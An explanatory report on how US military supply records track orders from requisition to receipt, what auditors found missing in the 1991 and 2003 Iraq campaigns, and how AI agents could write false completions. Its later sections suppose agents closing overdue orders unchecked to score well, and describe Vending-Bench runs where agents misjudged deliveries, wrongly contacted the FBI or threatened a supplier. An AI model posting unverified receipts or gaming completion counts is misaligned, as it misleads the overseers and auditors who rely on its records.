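# AI Agents and Military Logistics Records: Confirming That Supplies Arrived and Repairs Were Done

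## How a military order is recorded from request to receipt

Armed forces keep records of what they own, order, move and repair. With good records, a unit can ask for a part without knowing which warehouse holds it, and a commander can judge how many trucks will run next week. Most people who rely on the records never see the goods, and neither do many of the people who write them. Software already writes some entries, and AI agents, which are language-model systems that carry out tasks by operating other software, can write many more. Anyone who gives an agent access to a supply database has to decide what it may claim about goods it has never touched, a question that already applied to people and earlier software.

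The United States publishes its procedures in detail, which makes an American order easy to follow. Suppose an army unit overseas orders 200 oil filters for its trucks, to be shipped by sea as one pallet. The order produces at least eight kinds of record. Most are standard electronic messages, whose numbers appear in ELMS Support's *Document Identifier* (2026), a code list for users of a Defense Department logistics system.

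| Record | US message or form | Who writes it | What it asserts | Could the writer have seen the filters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requisition | 511R | The unit's supply clerk | The unit wants 200 filters | No |
| Supply status | 870S | The office that manages the stock | What that office is doing about the order | No |
| Release order and reply | 940R, 945A | The stock manager orders, the warehouse replies | The warehouse should release the filters; it has done so, or cannot | The warehouse, yes |
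| Shipment status | 856S | Usually the warehouse | A carrier took the filters on a given date | Usually |
| Port and transfer entries | DD Form 1384, manifest, tally | Transport and terminal staff | A numbered load passed a certain point | The load, but seldom the filters |
| Due-in record | The unit's own file | The unit's supply staff or system | Filters are on order or on their way | No |
| Posted receipt | Entry in the stock account | The receiving unit | The filters are in the unit's custody | Normally |
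| Receipt acknowledgement | 527R | The receiving unit, or a level above it | The filters arrived, or did not | Often |

### From the requisition to the truck

A requisition is a unit's formal order for supplies, and it records only what the unit wants. Its document number links later supply messages to it. The requisition goes to a source of supply, usually an inventory control point, which is an office that manages the stock of an item across many warehouses.

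The reply is a supply status message. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Status Reporting* (2024) distinguishes supply status, which covers action on goods that have not yet shipped, from shipment status, which gives actual shipping dates. According to LogTool, a reference site for supply staff, the code BA means that the item is being processed for release and shipment, and BB means that it is back-ordered. A manager who sends BA has checked a stock balance but has not looked at the shelf. Some supply status messages involve no manager, because the Defense Automatic Addressing System, the exchange that routes them, generates them itself when its checks on an item's identification call for it.

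Next the manager sends a release order to a warehouse, which gives someone the first reason to check whether the filters are actually there. If they are not, the warehouse denies the order. The manager passes on the denial with a special code, and the customer's system clears that quantity from its file until a later message accounts for it. A denial is valuable evidence because it comes from the place where the goods should be.

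If the filters are in stock, a carrier collects them and supplies a proof of shipment, which the transportation officer at the origin signs. USTRANSCOM's *Cargo Routing and Movement* (2026), a chapter of the US Transportation Command's military freight regulation, treats the signed copy as evidence that the shipper tendered a specific shipment to a carrier. The warehouse then sends its shipment status with the date of release, written by someone who could have watched the pallet leave.

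The message can still be wrong. When a shipment "is left off the truck" and has to travel later, the Defense Logistics Agency requires the sender to issue an updated message with the new date, carrier and tracking details. Until the update arrives, everyone later in the supply chain has a shipping date for a pallet that is still on the dock.

Some shipment statuses do not come from anyone near a dock. When a unit asks about a late order, the source of supply may write the status itself, using the warehouse's earlier confirmation. A "pseudo" shipment status covers release orders that no warehouse has confirmed. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Materiel Receipt Acknowledgement* (2022) tells offices that handle foreign customers' orders to respond to a pseudo status by searching past records for a valid one and, if there is none, possibly asking the freight forwarder or the customer what happened.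 All of these shipment statuses use the same message number, 856S.

### Through the ports

Transport staff track loads more than individual items such as filters, and they use a different number, the transportation control number. It has 17 characters and stays with a shipment from origin to consignee. It appears on DD Form 1384, the movement document that the shipper's transportation office prepares for cargo passing through a military air or water port, according to DFARS's *DD Form 1384, Transportation Control and Movement Document* (2026), part of the Pentagon's purchasing rules.

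Under the 2016 edition of the Defense Transportation Regulation's *Shipper, Transshipper, and Receiver Requirements and Procedures*, staff at a consolidation point next load the pallet into a shipping container with other cargo, fix a load list inside the door and seal the container. Most people who handle the shipment after that see only the container, not the pallet inside.

Even when someone counts a shipment, the count may not show how many items it contains. Under the regulation, ten loose items are ten pieces, but ten items banded together on a pallet are one piece. A port checker who counts one piece is therefore correct whether the pallet holds 200 filters or 150.

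At the loading port, staff record the date of arrival and draw up a manifest, mostly from data already in the movement documents. For containers under the main ocean contracts, an official also certifies that every container on the manifest was lifted aboard. The prescribed wording makes clear that this certification is "based on information provided" by the ocean carrier, not on the official's own observation. Few other entries in the chain have their source marked so clearly.

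The evidence improves briefly when cargo reaches the discharge port or airfield, because the people recording its arrival are beside it. At the port, a checker signs a tally of the actual pieces and notes the container and seal numbers. At airfields, staff circle each manifest line whose cargo was not on the aircraft and send a short-shipment report.

Other transport entries may also be made by people who did not observe what they record. For transit-time statistics, the port that loaded a ship supplies the discharge date, and the port that discharges it reports nothing. For some shipments inside the United States, the shipper may enter the date on which the consignee received the goods, taking it from the carrier's delivery receipt. When staff at a loading port write a contents list to a radio tag, they should take the details from linked documents and not open the shipment or its packing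 list. This rule is sensible, because opening every pallet would be slow and would invite theft, but it means that a contents list can pass through several systems without anyone checking the contents again. If four databases all show a quantity of 200, the figure may come from a single observation that was copied from one database to the others.

All this reporting supports in-transit visibility, the ability to see where a shipment is and what it contains between origin and destination. USTRANSCOM requires carriers to send movement data to IGC, the database designated for this purpose. The target is to report air, truck and rail moves between theatres within an hour of the event, and ocean shipments within 24 hours. A planner therefore sees the last event reported, which may not be the most recent one that occurred.

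Knowing what stock is already held is separate from tracking shipments, and depends on warehouse balances, locations and, for some items, serial numbers. The shipment status message carries data for both, with item identifiers for stock records and tag and transportation control numbers for tracking. But filters in a container at sea are not counted in any warehouse balance, and even perfect container tracking would not show how many filters the unit has in its storeroom.

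Finally, a truck brings the pallet to the unit's base. The carrier keeps a proof of delivery, which shows when it offered the shipment and when the consignee accepted it. The consignee's transportation officer or a representative signs this record and prints their name. The person who signs has seen the pallet but usually hasn't counted the items on it. The count usually happens later, and someone else may do it.

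### At the receiving unit

The unit has been expecting the filters for weeks. Its due-in record, the entry for goods ordered but not yet received, is built entirely from messages sent by others. The supply status created the record, and the shipment status updated it. When this record is missing, goods can be in transit without appearing in the receiver's records. A Marine Corps change request, DPAS's *Assignment of Orphan Status and Shipping Translations* (2025), describes status messages that reached a property and warehouse system with no matching due-in record. The system set them aside as exceptions, and the warehouse had no entry for the inbound shipment unless someone tracked down the messages manually.

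When the filters arrive, the unit posts a receipt to its stock or property account. The Defense Logistics Agency requires this whenever the government takes custody of goods at their final destination, whether or not it has accepted them. A posted receipt therefore shows that the unit has the filters, but not that they are what it ordered or that they work.

How thoroughly goods are inspected before a receipt is recorded also varies. The fullest public account covers the Defense Logistics Agency's own depots. According to the agency's *Materiel Receipt* (2024), depot staff inspect incoming goods for kind, count and condition. To check kind, an inspector may compare the part number on the bare item with its stock number, or may only check that the documents agree with the label. For most newly purchased goods, the depots do not verify the number on the bare item, with exceptions for nuclear-weapons-related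 and controlled items. If a factory puts the wrong filter in a correctly labelled box, a depot can therefore follow its procedures and still record the right filter as received.

Goods sometimes arrive without usable papers. Depot staff may then take the description for the receipt from advance notices, vendors' packing lists, transport records or the markings on the container. Depots treat the carrier's handover, the posting of the receipt and the storing of the goods as separate steps, and they hold back lower-priority orders until they have proof of storage. Staff can reverse a receipt that turns out to be wrong.

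The last message is the receipt acknowledgement, called the materiel receipt acknowledgement (MRA) in American usage. The unit normally sends it after posting the receipt, to tell the supplier whether the goods arrived, so the receipt and the acknowledgement should agree. However, a military service may let an intermediate supply organisation post the receipt to its own due-in record and acknowledge on behalf of the unit that ordered the goods. The service may also have the shipper prepare the acknowledgement in advance and send it with the shipment for the recipient to complete. This saves typing, but it means that a nearly complete statement of arrival exists before the goods have left.

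An acknowledgement can also fill a gap earlier in the record. If a warehouse never confirmed that it had released the filters, the supply system may use the acknowledgement to close the release order, since filters that arrived must have left the warehouse. This inference depends on the recipient having counted the filters correctly.

### Shipped, delivered, received, closed

Suppose the pallet reaches the base with 150 filters instead of 200. The order has *shipped* because a carrier took the pallet on the recorded date. The carrier has *delivered* it and holds a signature. The unit has *received* 150 filters once somebody counts them, and until then the number received is unknown. All of these statements can be true on the same afternoon, and anyone who substitutes one for another will miscount by 50 filters.

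Unlike the other terms, *closed* describes the paperwork. An inventory control point keeps its record of a shipped order open until the customer confirms receipt, the customer reports non-receipt, or the customer's failure to acknowledge goes into a management report. Only the first of these requires any filters to have arrived, so a closed order alone is not evidence that they did. The deadlines and codes that lead to closure vary with the route.

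The missing 50 also show why it is useful to keep supply records and movement records separate. USTRANSCOM's *Transportation Discrepancy Report (TDR)* (2026) covers losses and damage for which a carrier is responsible. Errors that are wholly the shipper's, such as a wrong item or a short-packed box, go into a supply discrepancy report. If the supply source loaded a container for a single consignee, and that consignee opens it with the original seals intact, a shortage counts as a supply discrepancy, presumably because nobody could have got into the container on the way. Cargo under the strategic-lift contracts follows other rules.

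A supply record covers what an organisation has ordered, owns or holds, and in what quantity. A movement record covers where a load went and who had charge of it. A maintenance record covers what work someone did on a piece of equipment, usually under a work order. When a storeroom issues a filter for a truck, the supply record changes, but a mechanic still has to fit the filter.

### Agents, bots and what they can know

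Two kinds of software can write entries in this chain. A scripted bot repeats fixed steps in other programs without a language model, which vendors call robotic process automation. For instance, it might copy shipping dates from a carrier's website into the unit's file every night. An AI agent chooses its own steps. Told to "clear the overdue orders", it might read a carrier's email, conclude that the filters had arrived, open the stock system and post a receipt for 200. A bot's errors are easier to trace because they tend to recur in the same way, while an agent may handle the same task differently from one day to the next.

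Physical confirmation is evidence produced by contact with the goods or equipment, such as a count, a scan, a sensor reading or a recipient's signature. If a storekeeper cuts the wrapping on a pallet and counts 150 filters, that count is physical confirmation. If the agent has already posted 200, its entry is a false completion, a record that a delivery, order or repair is complete when it is not. A false completion does not require deceit. In this case, the agent had a real signature for the pallet and took "delivered" to mean "received", a mistake that a tired clerk could also make.

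An AI agent can still write a requisition, a supply status or a due-in record, since nobody needs to see a filter to know what those records state. It can also truthfully record that the carrier reported delivering one pallet on a certain date, much as the port official certifies a loading based on the ocean carrier's information. But to record the receipt of 200 filters, the agent needs a person's count or a reading taken from the goods by a device.

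## What the supply records missed in the 1991 and 2003 Iraq campaigns

In the 1991 and 2003 campaigns against Iraq, American supply records often lacked the count or reading that would show that goods had arrived. People and conventional software kept those records, not AI agents. The two wars are still useful evidence because government auditors later worked out which entries were missing and what units did once they stopped trusting the remaining entries.

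### Containers of "general cargo"

For the 1991 campaign, military and civilian staff in Saudi Arabia unloaded 576 ships and 10,002 aircraft from August 1990 to March 1991. They were preparing for a long ground war, but the ground fighting ended within 100 hours. Much of the public account of the supplies comes from *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a report by GAO, then the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report's description of the ports is second-hand, because GAO staff did no audit work in the Gulf and relied on Army bodies that had studied the campaign and on people at American commands who had been there.

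Staff at depots in the United States did not properly describe the goods they packed into containers, and the documents for many containers listed only "general cargo". A port worker in Saudi Arabia could see that a container had arrived but had to open it to find out what was in it or who had ordered it. This slowed ports that already lacked the people and machines to clear containers as fast as ships unloaded them. Thousands of containers piled up, and new arrivals buried older ones, so some of those that had waited longest were among the last to leave.

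Record-keeping also failed when supplies arrived. According to GAO, nobody had set up a procedure to document incoming supplies, and usually nobody told a unit that its order had reached the theatre. Some units took goods meant for others without signing for them. A waiting unit could not tell whether its order was stuck in a Saudi port or had never left America. Army officials told the auditors that units were ordering items that were already in the theatre but that nobody could find.

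Helicopter and aircraft repair parts are the clearest example. Army aviation units in the Gulf reported a shortage of key parts. Parts managers in the United States replied that there were plenty in the theatre, but that nobody could locate them or get them to the units. Both groups were right. The parts had been shipped but had not reached the mechanics, and there was no record of the steps in between.

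### The journey home

GAO does not say how many containers staff opened on the way out. Its figure of about 35,000 containers is for the return journey, which had problems for different reasons. After the ceasefire the president wanted the troops home quickly. Units packed in a hurry, usually without listing what they packed, or left their goods behind for others to pack. At American ports, military teams had to open most of the containers entering the country to find out what was inside and where it should probably go. Thousands of the containers had never reached a unit. They were still at sea or in Saudi ports when the war ended, and the Army sent them back unopened, with no return documents.

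The numbers stencilled on the containers were of little help because units had painted their own designations or desert camouflage over them. Ships' manifests listed some containers that were not aboard and omitted others that were.

As a result, the Army could not distinguish a lost container from a misdirected one. The XVIII Airborne Corps said that it never received about 50 of its containers. Transport officials thought that some had probably gone to a depot by mistake. They suspected that the corps had the wrong numbers for the others, or that someone had repacked the goods into different containers on the way. Units of the 82nd Airborne Division were certain that items they had packed were missing, but without packing lists they could not establish exactly which ones. GAO doubted that anyone would ever settle the matter.

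The depots that received the returning goods counted them item by item. Staff can normally detect losses by comparing the count with a due-in record, which lists what should arrive, and with a document that travels with the goods. In 1991 they had no reliable notice of what was coming and often no document, so they could not tell whether anything had disappeared on the way.

The missing records had costs that are easier to measure. The Army's tank and vehicle command tried to allow for returning parts when it decided what to buy, but in the three cases GAO examined, between 7 and 550 percent more parts came back than expected. Late fees on leased containers were an estimated $1,500 per container on average, and about $52.5 million in total for the return. The Defense Department later told GAO, however, that it had accounted for nearly all of the returned goods, so most of them had evidently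 been unrecorded rather than lost.

### $1.2 billion without an acknowledgement

The Defense Department expected the same problems in future wars unless it got better at tracking goods in transit. It began planning a new tracking system but did not solve the problem before the second Iraq war. According to *Operation Iraqi Freedom and Logistics Transformation*, when Congressman Joel Hefley opened a hearing on the lessons of that war in March 2004, he wanted to know why, after nearly ten years of reform, commanders still lacked "total asset visibility", meaning knowledge of what supplies the forces had and where they were.

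The best-known figure from the 2003 campaign is a $1.2 billion discrepancy between the materiel shipped to Army activities in the theatre and the materiel those activities acknowledged receiving. GAO reported it in *Defense Logistics*, a December 18, 2003, letter to a congressional subcommittee chairman.

The figure was preliminary. GAO's staff had visited Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar but not Iraq, and they had not verified all of their data. The figure also compared shipments with messages acknowledging receipt. Route Fifty's *GAO briefs lawmakers on Iraq battlefield logistics troubles* (2003) described it as the gap between what was shipped and what units "received", which leaves out the acknowledgement and makes the sum sound like the value of missing goods. GAO kept the word "acknowledgement" when it cited the figure again in a wider audit of the department's business systems.

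Goods could be shipped and never acknowledged for several reasons. A unit might have had its oil filters on the shelf but no working data link. A pallet might have been waiting in Kuwait for a truck, or another unit might have taken it. But Army officials also told GAO that vehicles and expensive communications and computer equipment had disappeared from distribution points in Kuwait. The $1.2 billion total for goods shipped but never acknowledged does not separate these cases, so it is not a measure of theft or loss.

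By 2003 the forces had radio tags that might have narrowed the gap in the supply records by transmitting a list of a shipment's contents to readers along the route. US Central Command, which ran the war, required the tags on shipments "whenever feasible". But units and shippers used them unevenly, staff lacked training, and many units could not access or fully use the tracking systems. GAO's *Defense Logistics* (August 2005), which compares the two wars, adds that the tags on some incoming shipments were incomplete. Staff had to open and sort those shipments, as port workers had done with the "general cargo" of 1991. In October 2003 the Defense Department made the tags standard practice for all its branches.

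The return of supplies also went badly again. At the distribution centre in Kuwait, GAO's staff found many acres of pallets, containers and boxes, hundreds of which units leaving Iraq had sent back without the required descriptions or shipping papers. Broken parts were mixed with usable ones, some containers were still unopened, and desert conditions were visibly damaging some of the stock. The military may well have been ordering the same parts from the United States at the time.

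### Ordering twice and stripping vehicles

Units that could not track their orders placed them again. GAO reported that many requisitions were duplicated in 2003 and blamed poor visibility. The Defense Department's report to Congress on the 1991 campaign, as GAO summarises it, gave a slightly different cause: the system took so long to process orders that units lost confidence in it, submitted multiple requisitions and abused the priority codes that mark an order as urgent.

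Early in the 1991 deployment, high-priority orders overwhelmed the Defense Logistics Agency, which at first filled them in the order they arrived. Officials in the theatre confirmed that most orders from there carried the high-priority code. Each unit had a good reason to mark its order urgent, but once nearly everyone did so, the code no longer helped supply managers tell an order for a grounded helicopter from a routine restock. Similarly, duplicate orders protected the units that placed them but took up transport and inflated the demand that managers saw.

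The other response was to strip some vehicles for parts to keep others running, as units did in 2003 when deployed forces ran short of tyres, tank track, helicopter parts and radio batteries. According to GAO, some of the missing parts were not in the Defense Department's stock, and others existed but nobody could locate them. Better records would have helped only with the second group.

The same thing had happened in 1991, when parts for tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles were generally available in Saudi Arabia but did not reach combat units. GAO reported that mechanics and supply staff "scrounged" for parts outside the formal system. This also distorts the records, but in the opposite direction from duplicate ordering, because when a mechanic takes a starter motor from a wrecked truck, the need for one may never appear as an order.

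### Too few trucks

A simpler explanation for much of this may be that the supplies were late because there were too few trucks to carry them, and better records would have changed little. GAO's comparison of the two wars has a good deal of evidence for this view. The facts in the table come from that comparison, and the last column is an inference from them.

| Problem | 1991 | 2003 | Would accurate records alone have solved it? |
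|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | Over half of the heavy transport was commercial trucks under contract or trucks from other nations | The support command in Kuwait had 515 of the 930 light and medium trucks it needed when combat began | No |
| Support staff | Combat units deployed ahead of support units | Combat units again had priority, and support staff were too few and often untrained | No |
| Communications | Doctrine assumed supply lines of up to 90 miles, but some bases were over 600 miles from the main supply bases | Distances were too great for radio, bandwidth was short and systems were incompatible | No, since an accurate entry still had to reach its users |
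| Contents of shipments | Descriptions were vague or missing | Radio tags were incomplete and some mixed loads lacked full destination markings | Mostly |
| Arrivals | No procedure existed for recording them | A base in Iraq had 17 containers of ration packs for over a week without knowing it | Yes |

The shortage was worst for the units that advanced furthest. The 3rd Infantry Division covered 400 miles from Kuwait to Baghdad in 21 days, and Government Executive's *Logistics woes plagued Army division during, after Iraq war* (2003) quotes the division's report that many units "operated dangerously low on ammunition, fuel, water and other sustainment items". Better records could not have provided more trucks, which had to carry bottled water for longer than planned. A sandstorm a few days into the advance also delayed supplies.

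*Sustainment of Army Forces in Operation Iraqi Freedom* (Peltz, Halliday and colleagues, 2005) covers how well the Army supplied its troops from the start of ground combat to the fall of Baghdad. The study comes from RAND, a policy institute that does much of the Army's research. The researchers treat the truck shortage and the lack of in-transit visibility as separate subjects, and they devote an appendix to truck availability. They also note that food, water and ammunition had priority. A spare part could therefore be late even if everyone knew where it was, because more urgent supplies had taken the space on the truck.

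Some items were short everywhere. An earlier GAO report, also titled *Defense Logistics* (April 2005), examined nine items that looked likely to have run short and found that seven had. In August 2003 the Army had 505 tyres for its five-ton trucks, against a worldwide demand of 4,828 a month. It had not updated its requirements for wartime reserves of spare parts since 1999. GAO named poor distribution as a cause of four of the seven shortages, which included badly packed shipments, too few staff and vehicles, and confusion over who was in charge, as well as weak information systems. It attributed the shortages of tank track, batteries and armoured Humvees to other causes, such as bad forecasts, late funding and slow purchasing. Because GAO chose the nine items for their likely problems, these proportions do not hold for supplies in general, but the findings show that a unit could lack a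 part for reasons unrelated to tracking.

Ration packs got stuck in 2003 for two reasons, and only one was a shortage of trucks. At one point 1.4 million of them sat at a port waiting for transport, and contractors who moved rations from the ports sometimes had only 50 of the 80 trucks they needed. The 17 containers in the table, however, had already reached a supply base inside Iraq and went unused because nobody at the base knew about them.

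The shortage of trucks and the lack of information about shipments also made each other worse. Senior commanders could not decide what should move first because they did not know what was on its way to them, so scarce trucks did not always carry what mattered most. Staff in Kuwait had to break up and repack mixed pallets before sending them on, and in the autumn of 2003 they still had to do this for 30 percent of the pallets that arrived. A lack of transport also leaves goods in depots and ports, where they are easier to lose track of. These goods have been shipped but not acknowledged as received, so the truck shortage may explain part of the $1.2 billion discrepancy in the supply accounts.

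The leading units probably ran short of supplies during the advance on Baghdad more because there were too few trucks and support troops than because records were poor. Poor records better explain the duplicate orders, the unnoticed containers and the acres of unsorted parts.

### Missing entries and false ones

The records of both wars contained errors, such as manifests that listed containers not on the ship, but the main fault was missing entries. People had not described contents, logged arrivals or sent acknowledgements. An auditor with one list of what was shipped and another of what units acknowledged can find missing entries from a desk, by comparing the lists and asking about every order that appears only on the first. The $1.2 billion gap, though alarming, gave investigators a place to start.

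In a later case, blank fields in the records were useful to auditors. The United States gave Iraq's forces equipment to fight ISIS and tracked it through a web-based system. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD Unable to Track Equipment Given to Iraqi Forces, GAO Finds* reports that GAO reviewed 566 completed requisitions and that none had a recorded date of arrival at its final destination. The Defense Department replied that data might have failed to transfer from other military systems, or that some of its offices might not have reported the dates. The shipments may still have arrived, but because the blanks were visible, GAO could say that the department had no assurance that the equipment had reached the right people.

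Suppose that in the summer of 2003 the Army had told an AI agent to clear the overdue acknowledgements, and the agent had acknowledged every shipped order as received in full. The $1.2 billion gap would have shrunk towards zero even though no supplies had moved. The agent's entry would have been correct for the unit that had its filters but no data link. The entries for the pallet still in Kuwait and the stolen radio would have been false completions, but they would have looked the same as the correct one.

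The auditors would then have lost their list of orders to ask about. They could still have seen the unsorted parts at the distribution centre in Kuwait, but nothing in the accounts would have linked those parts to the units that were short of them. If a mechanic had complained that his order never came, the record would have shown that it had. Someone would have had to go to the units and count what they had to find out which acknowledgements were false.

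## Where AI agents handle logistics records and how they misreport

As of December 2026, no public source shows an AI agent posting receipts to a military stock account or telling suppliers that goods had arrived. The agents that American commands have described mostly read records, and some draft plans or answers from what they read. Scripted bots, however, do write to supply systems. Most of the evidence on how agents misreport arrivals comes from civilian tests in which an agent runs a shop or a vending machine.

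### Reading, drafting and writing

If an agent can write logistics records as well as read them, its mistakes can go beyond wrong answers and stay in the records for everyone who checks them later.

Transportation Command has described one read-only tool, which summarises aircraft movements. During Operation Epic Fury, the American war with Iran that began in February 2026, the command seated data scientists beside its operations staff and gave them 24 hours to produce a first version of whatever the staff needed. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they built about 33 apps in the first two weeks. The summary tool was one of these, and it used the aircraft movements and cargo flows held in Maven Smart System, a Palantir data platform. When the commander asked each morning what had happened in the last 24 hours, the tool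 took about 15 seconds to summarise the movements, including how many were late. The same briefing used to take four or five people several hours.

The summary doesn't change any supply records, but it depends on the events that carriers and ports report. The command's target allows 24 hours to report an ocean movement, so this morning's summary could list a ship as late even though it docked last night. Someone assembling the briefing by hand might have called the port to check.

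The Defense Logistics Agency's order-status assistant, Loggie, also mainly reads records. In the agency's *A conversation with the chief information officer* (2026), its technology chief, Adarryl Roberts, says many customers call to ask "Where's my stuff?" He wants them to find out for themselves through Loggie and an online portal, which also lets them cancel orders. A cancellation is a written entry, but it records only what the customer wants. According to GovCIO Media's *AI's Impact on Warfighting Starts With Logistics*, help-desk staff have to go through 24 or 25 systems to answer the same question, and the agency has already deployed AI agents in customer service and IT.

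An assistant that cannot write to any record may still cause a false receipt. Suppose it tells a supply clerk that the oil filters "were delivered on Tuesday" because the carrier has a signature. The clerk may then post 200 filters as received without walking to the storeroom, and the stock account will show an ordinary entry under the clerk's name. Having the assistant consult 25 systems would not help much, since several of them may have copied the same figure from one another. The clerk could make the same mistake without an official logistics tool. GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's AI platform for unclassified work, has 1.5 million active users, according to *From backlogs to battle-ready* (2026), a Google Public Sector advertising feature that quotes Pentagon officials. Any user who handles supplies could paste in a carrier's email and ask whether an order has arrived.

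A Marine planner who wants to know whether a deployed unit has what it needs must now query several databases and build a spreadsheet, which can take days. Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026) describes Manifest, a "decision engine" from a company called Tagup that takes in supply and maintenance data and proposes what to send where. A handful of Marine units already use it, and Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, is testing whether it can compare courses of action for a whole theatre within hours. Tagup credits it with a 25 percent cut in purchasing costs in Marine medical logistics. The planner still chooses among the options, but they are based on entries such as "repair complete", and the software cannot confirm from a database that a truck was repaired.

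The advertising feature also describes Quartermaster AI, a proof of concept by the contractor Accenture Federal Services. It uses four agents to check a parts order against stock numbers, and can then approve the order, reject it, propose an alternative or send it to a person. The company says this takes under three minutes, compared with 45 minutes to more than a day by hand. The feature presents the system as an example of what agencies could build, and does not describe a depot using it. An agent can judge an order without seeing any goods, so automatically approving orders would be less risky than automatically confirming that goods had arrived.

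| System | What it does | Access to records | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation Command's daily summary | Reports the last day's movements and delays | Reads | Used in the Iran war |
| Loggie and the customer portal | Give the status of orders; the portal also takes cancellations | Reads, apart from cancellations | In use |
| Manifest | Proposes what to send where | Reads and drafts | In use by some Marine units, on trial for a theatre |
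| Weapons Support's scripted bots | Notify suppliers, retrieve proofs of delivery, tidy up contract actions | Reads and writes | In use |
| Quartermaster AI | Approves, rejects or refers parts orders | Would write approvals | Proof of concept |

### Nearly 200 bots

*'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reported in September 2026 that, according to the agency's technology chief, nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" were already running autonomously. Other accounts of the agency make it unlikely that all of these bots are language models with access to stock accounts. If they were, false receipts would be an urgent problem.

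The agency has been building scripted bots for years. In December 2021, Nextgov's *Defense Logistics Agency Enlists ‘Citizen Developers’ to Grow its RPA Bot Army* (2021) reported that it was adding 40 a year and planned to double that rate. At 40 a year, it would have added about 190 by September 2026, none of them using a language model, although it has presumably retired some. In *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality* (Mahoney, 2026), Roberts says that automated bots can do the work of more than a dozen employees, but that AI systems are not yet completely trustworthy and should be "a decision enabler, not a decision maker". In March he still spoke of a "digital employee" as something in the future. By August, according to Google Public Sector, he counted about 55 AI uses in production and another 200 in the backlog.

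These figures measure different things, and one use may involve several bots, so they do not show how many agents there are. The 200 most likely include many scripted bots, some perhaps with a language model attached for a single step such as reading an email. There seems to be no public list of what each bot is allowed to write.

One group of the scripted bots, built by employees of the agency's Weapons Support branch, is better documented. The employees map each process with the people who do the work before they build a bot, then test it under conditions in which it should succeed and conditions in which it should fail. *Bot boost* (Skelton, 2026) reports that the bots have completed more than 75,000 records across 20 uses and saved about 18,000 hours of labour, or about 14 minutes a record. Skelton does not list receipt posting among the bots' tasks. The closest listed task is retrieving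 proof of delivery, in which a bot fetches the evidence that somebody signed for a pallet. This is safe as long as nobody treats the signature as confirmation of how many filters arrived.

*Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations* (Goulait, 2026) describes an effort that began in July 2026 to bring the agency's data into one cloud platform, so that staff can see on one screen which bin an item is in at any of its warehouses. The centre's director says the next step could be background agents that flag matters for people to review. With one more permission, an agent that flags overdue orders could also close them.

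### How an agent comes to record an arrival

By the time a pallet of filters reaches a base, an agent can read the requisition, supply status, shipment status, manifest and carrier's forecast. All of these can exist before anyone at the base has handled the filters. If nobody then counts the filters, no new document appears. An agent told to update the records therefore has several documents suggesting that the order is complete and nothing to contradict them.

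The simplest error is to record a shipment as received because its expected delivery date has come. If the carrier forecasts delivery on the 12th, the agent may post the receipt that day while the truck is still in a queue at the port. Waiting for the carrier's delivery notice avoids this error, but the agent can still misreport what arrived, because the notice covers the pallet and not its contents.

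Freight records also make it easy to mistake part of a shipment for the whole. A banded pallet counts as one piece, so after a notice that one piece out of one has arrived, an agent may record all 200 filters ordered as received when the pallet holds only 150. If the supplier splits the order between two pallets, both carrying the original document number, the agent may close the order when the first arrives, while the other 100 filters are still at sea.

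Matching an arrival to the wrong document number is harder to notice. A unit that cannot track its March order for 200 filters may order them again in April. When the March filters arrive, an agent that matches deliveries by item name and quantity could record them against the April order. Counting the filters would not reveal the error, because the storeroom count would still agree with the stock balance. But the March order would look overdue, and the supplier would believe that the April filters had arrived while they were still on their way.

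An agent's instructions can also push it towards a false entry. If a manager asks for a short list of overdue orders and judges the agent by the list's length, the agent can do well by finding out what happened to each order or, more quickly, by closing the oldest ones without checking them. The Weapons Support bots have a published total of completed records. If an agent with more freedom were judged by such a total, a false completion would count as much as a true one. Faulty software can add further errors, for example by returning a success message for an entry it failed to save.

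Agents can also report that goods are missing when they have arrived. An agent that checks a storeroom file an hour before the storekeeper updates it may make this mistake, and the supplier may then send the goods again or start a claim against the carrier.

Published tests have found agents both reporting arrivals that hadn't happened and missing ones that had. The errors involving partial shipments, document numbers and backlogs are inferred from how the records work, and nobody has published how often an agent would make them with real supply files.

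### Vending machines and late deliveries

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) provides the best evidence on dates. It put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent began with $500, paid a $2 daily fee and ordered its stock by email. It could not touch the machine, so it had to instruct a second agent, which stood in for a human worker, to fill it. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

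When an agent placed an order, the supplier's confirmation gave an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, many agents assumed the goods had arrived and told the second agent to restock the machine. If the delivery came later that day, the second agent reported that the items were not in the inventory. The first agent could have resolved this by waiting for the email announcing the delivery or by checking again in the afternoon.

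Instead, some runs failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average result, $2,218 in cash and stock, but in its shortest run it announced that the business had closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. o3-mini's worst run began with the same mistake about a delivery. The model later stopped using its tools correctly and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku made the opposite error. It checked the inventory once, before the goods came, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. By the end it was threatening the supplier with legal action at one second's notice.

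A supply officer would worry less about the threats than about the mistake that preceded them, a wrong belief about a delivery. In the simulation, that mistake produced an error message within a day. A military stock system would generally accept a mistaken receipt for 200 filters if the entry was in the right format, and the mistake might go unnoticed until a mechanic asked for a filter.

A longer memory would probably not have helped. Backlund and Petersson found little correlation (0.167) across nine models between the day a model stopped selling and the day its memory filled up. When they varied GPT-4o mini's memory, the versions with more memory did worse. Asking about the physical work may have been more useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often questioned the second agent about what it had done, while other models generally gave an instruction and moved on. One run of Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered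 after the model noticed that a delivery email was dated later than its own failed attempt to restock.

The paper reports that runs usually failed over a delivery, but it does not count how many did. Its human comparison was one person, who played for five hours and finished with $844 without going bankrupt. The models it tested are all long out of date.

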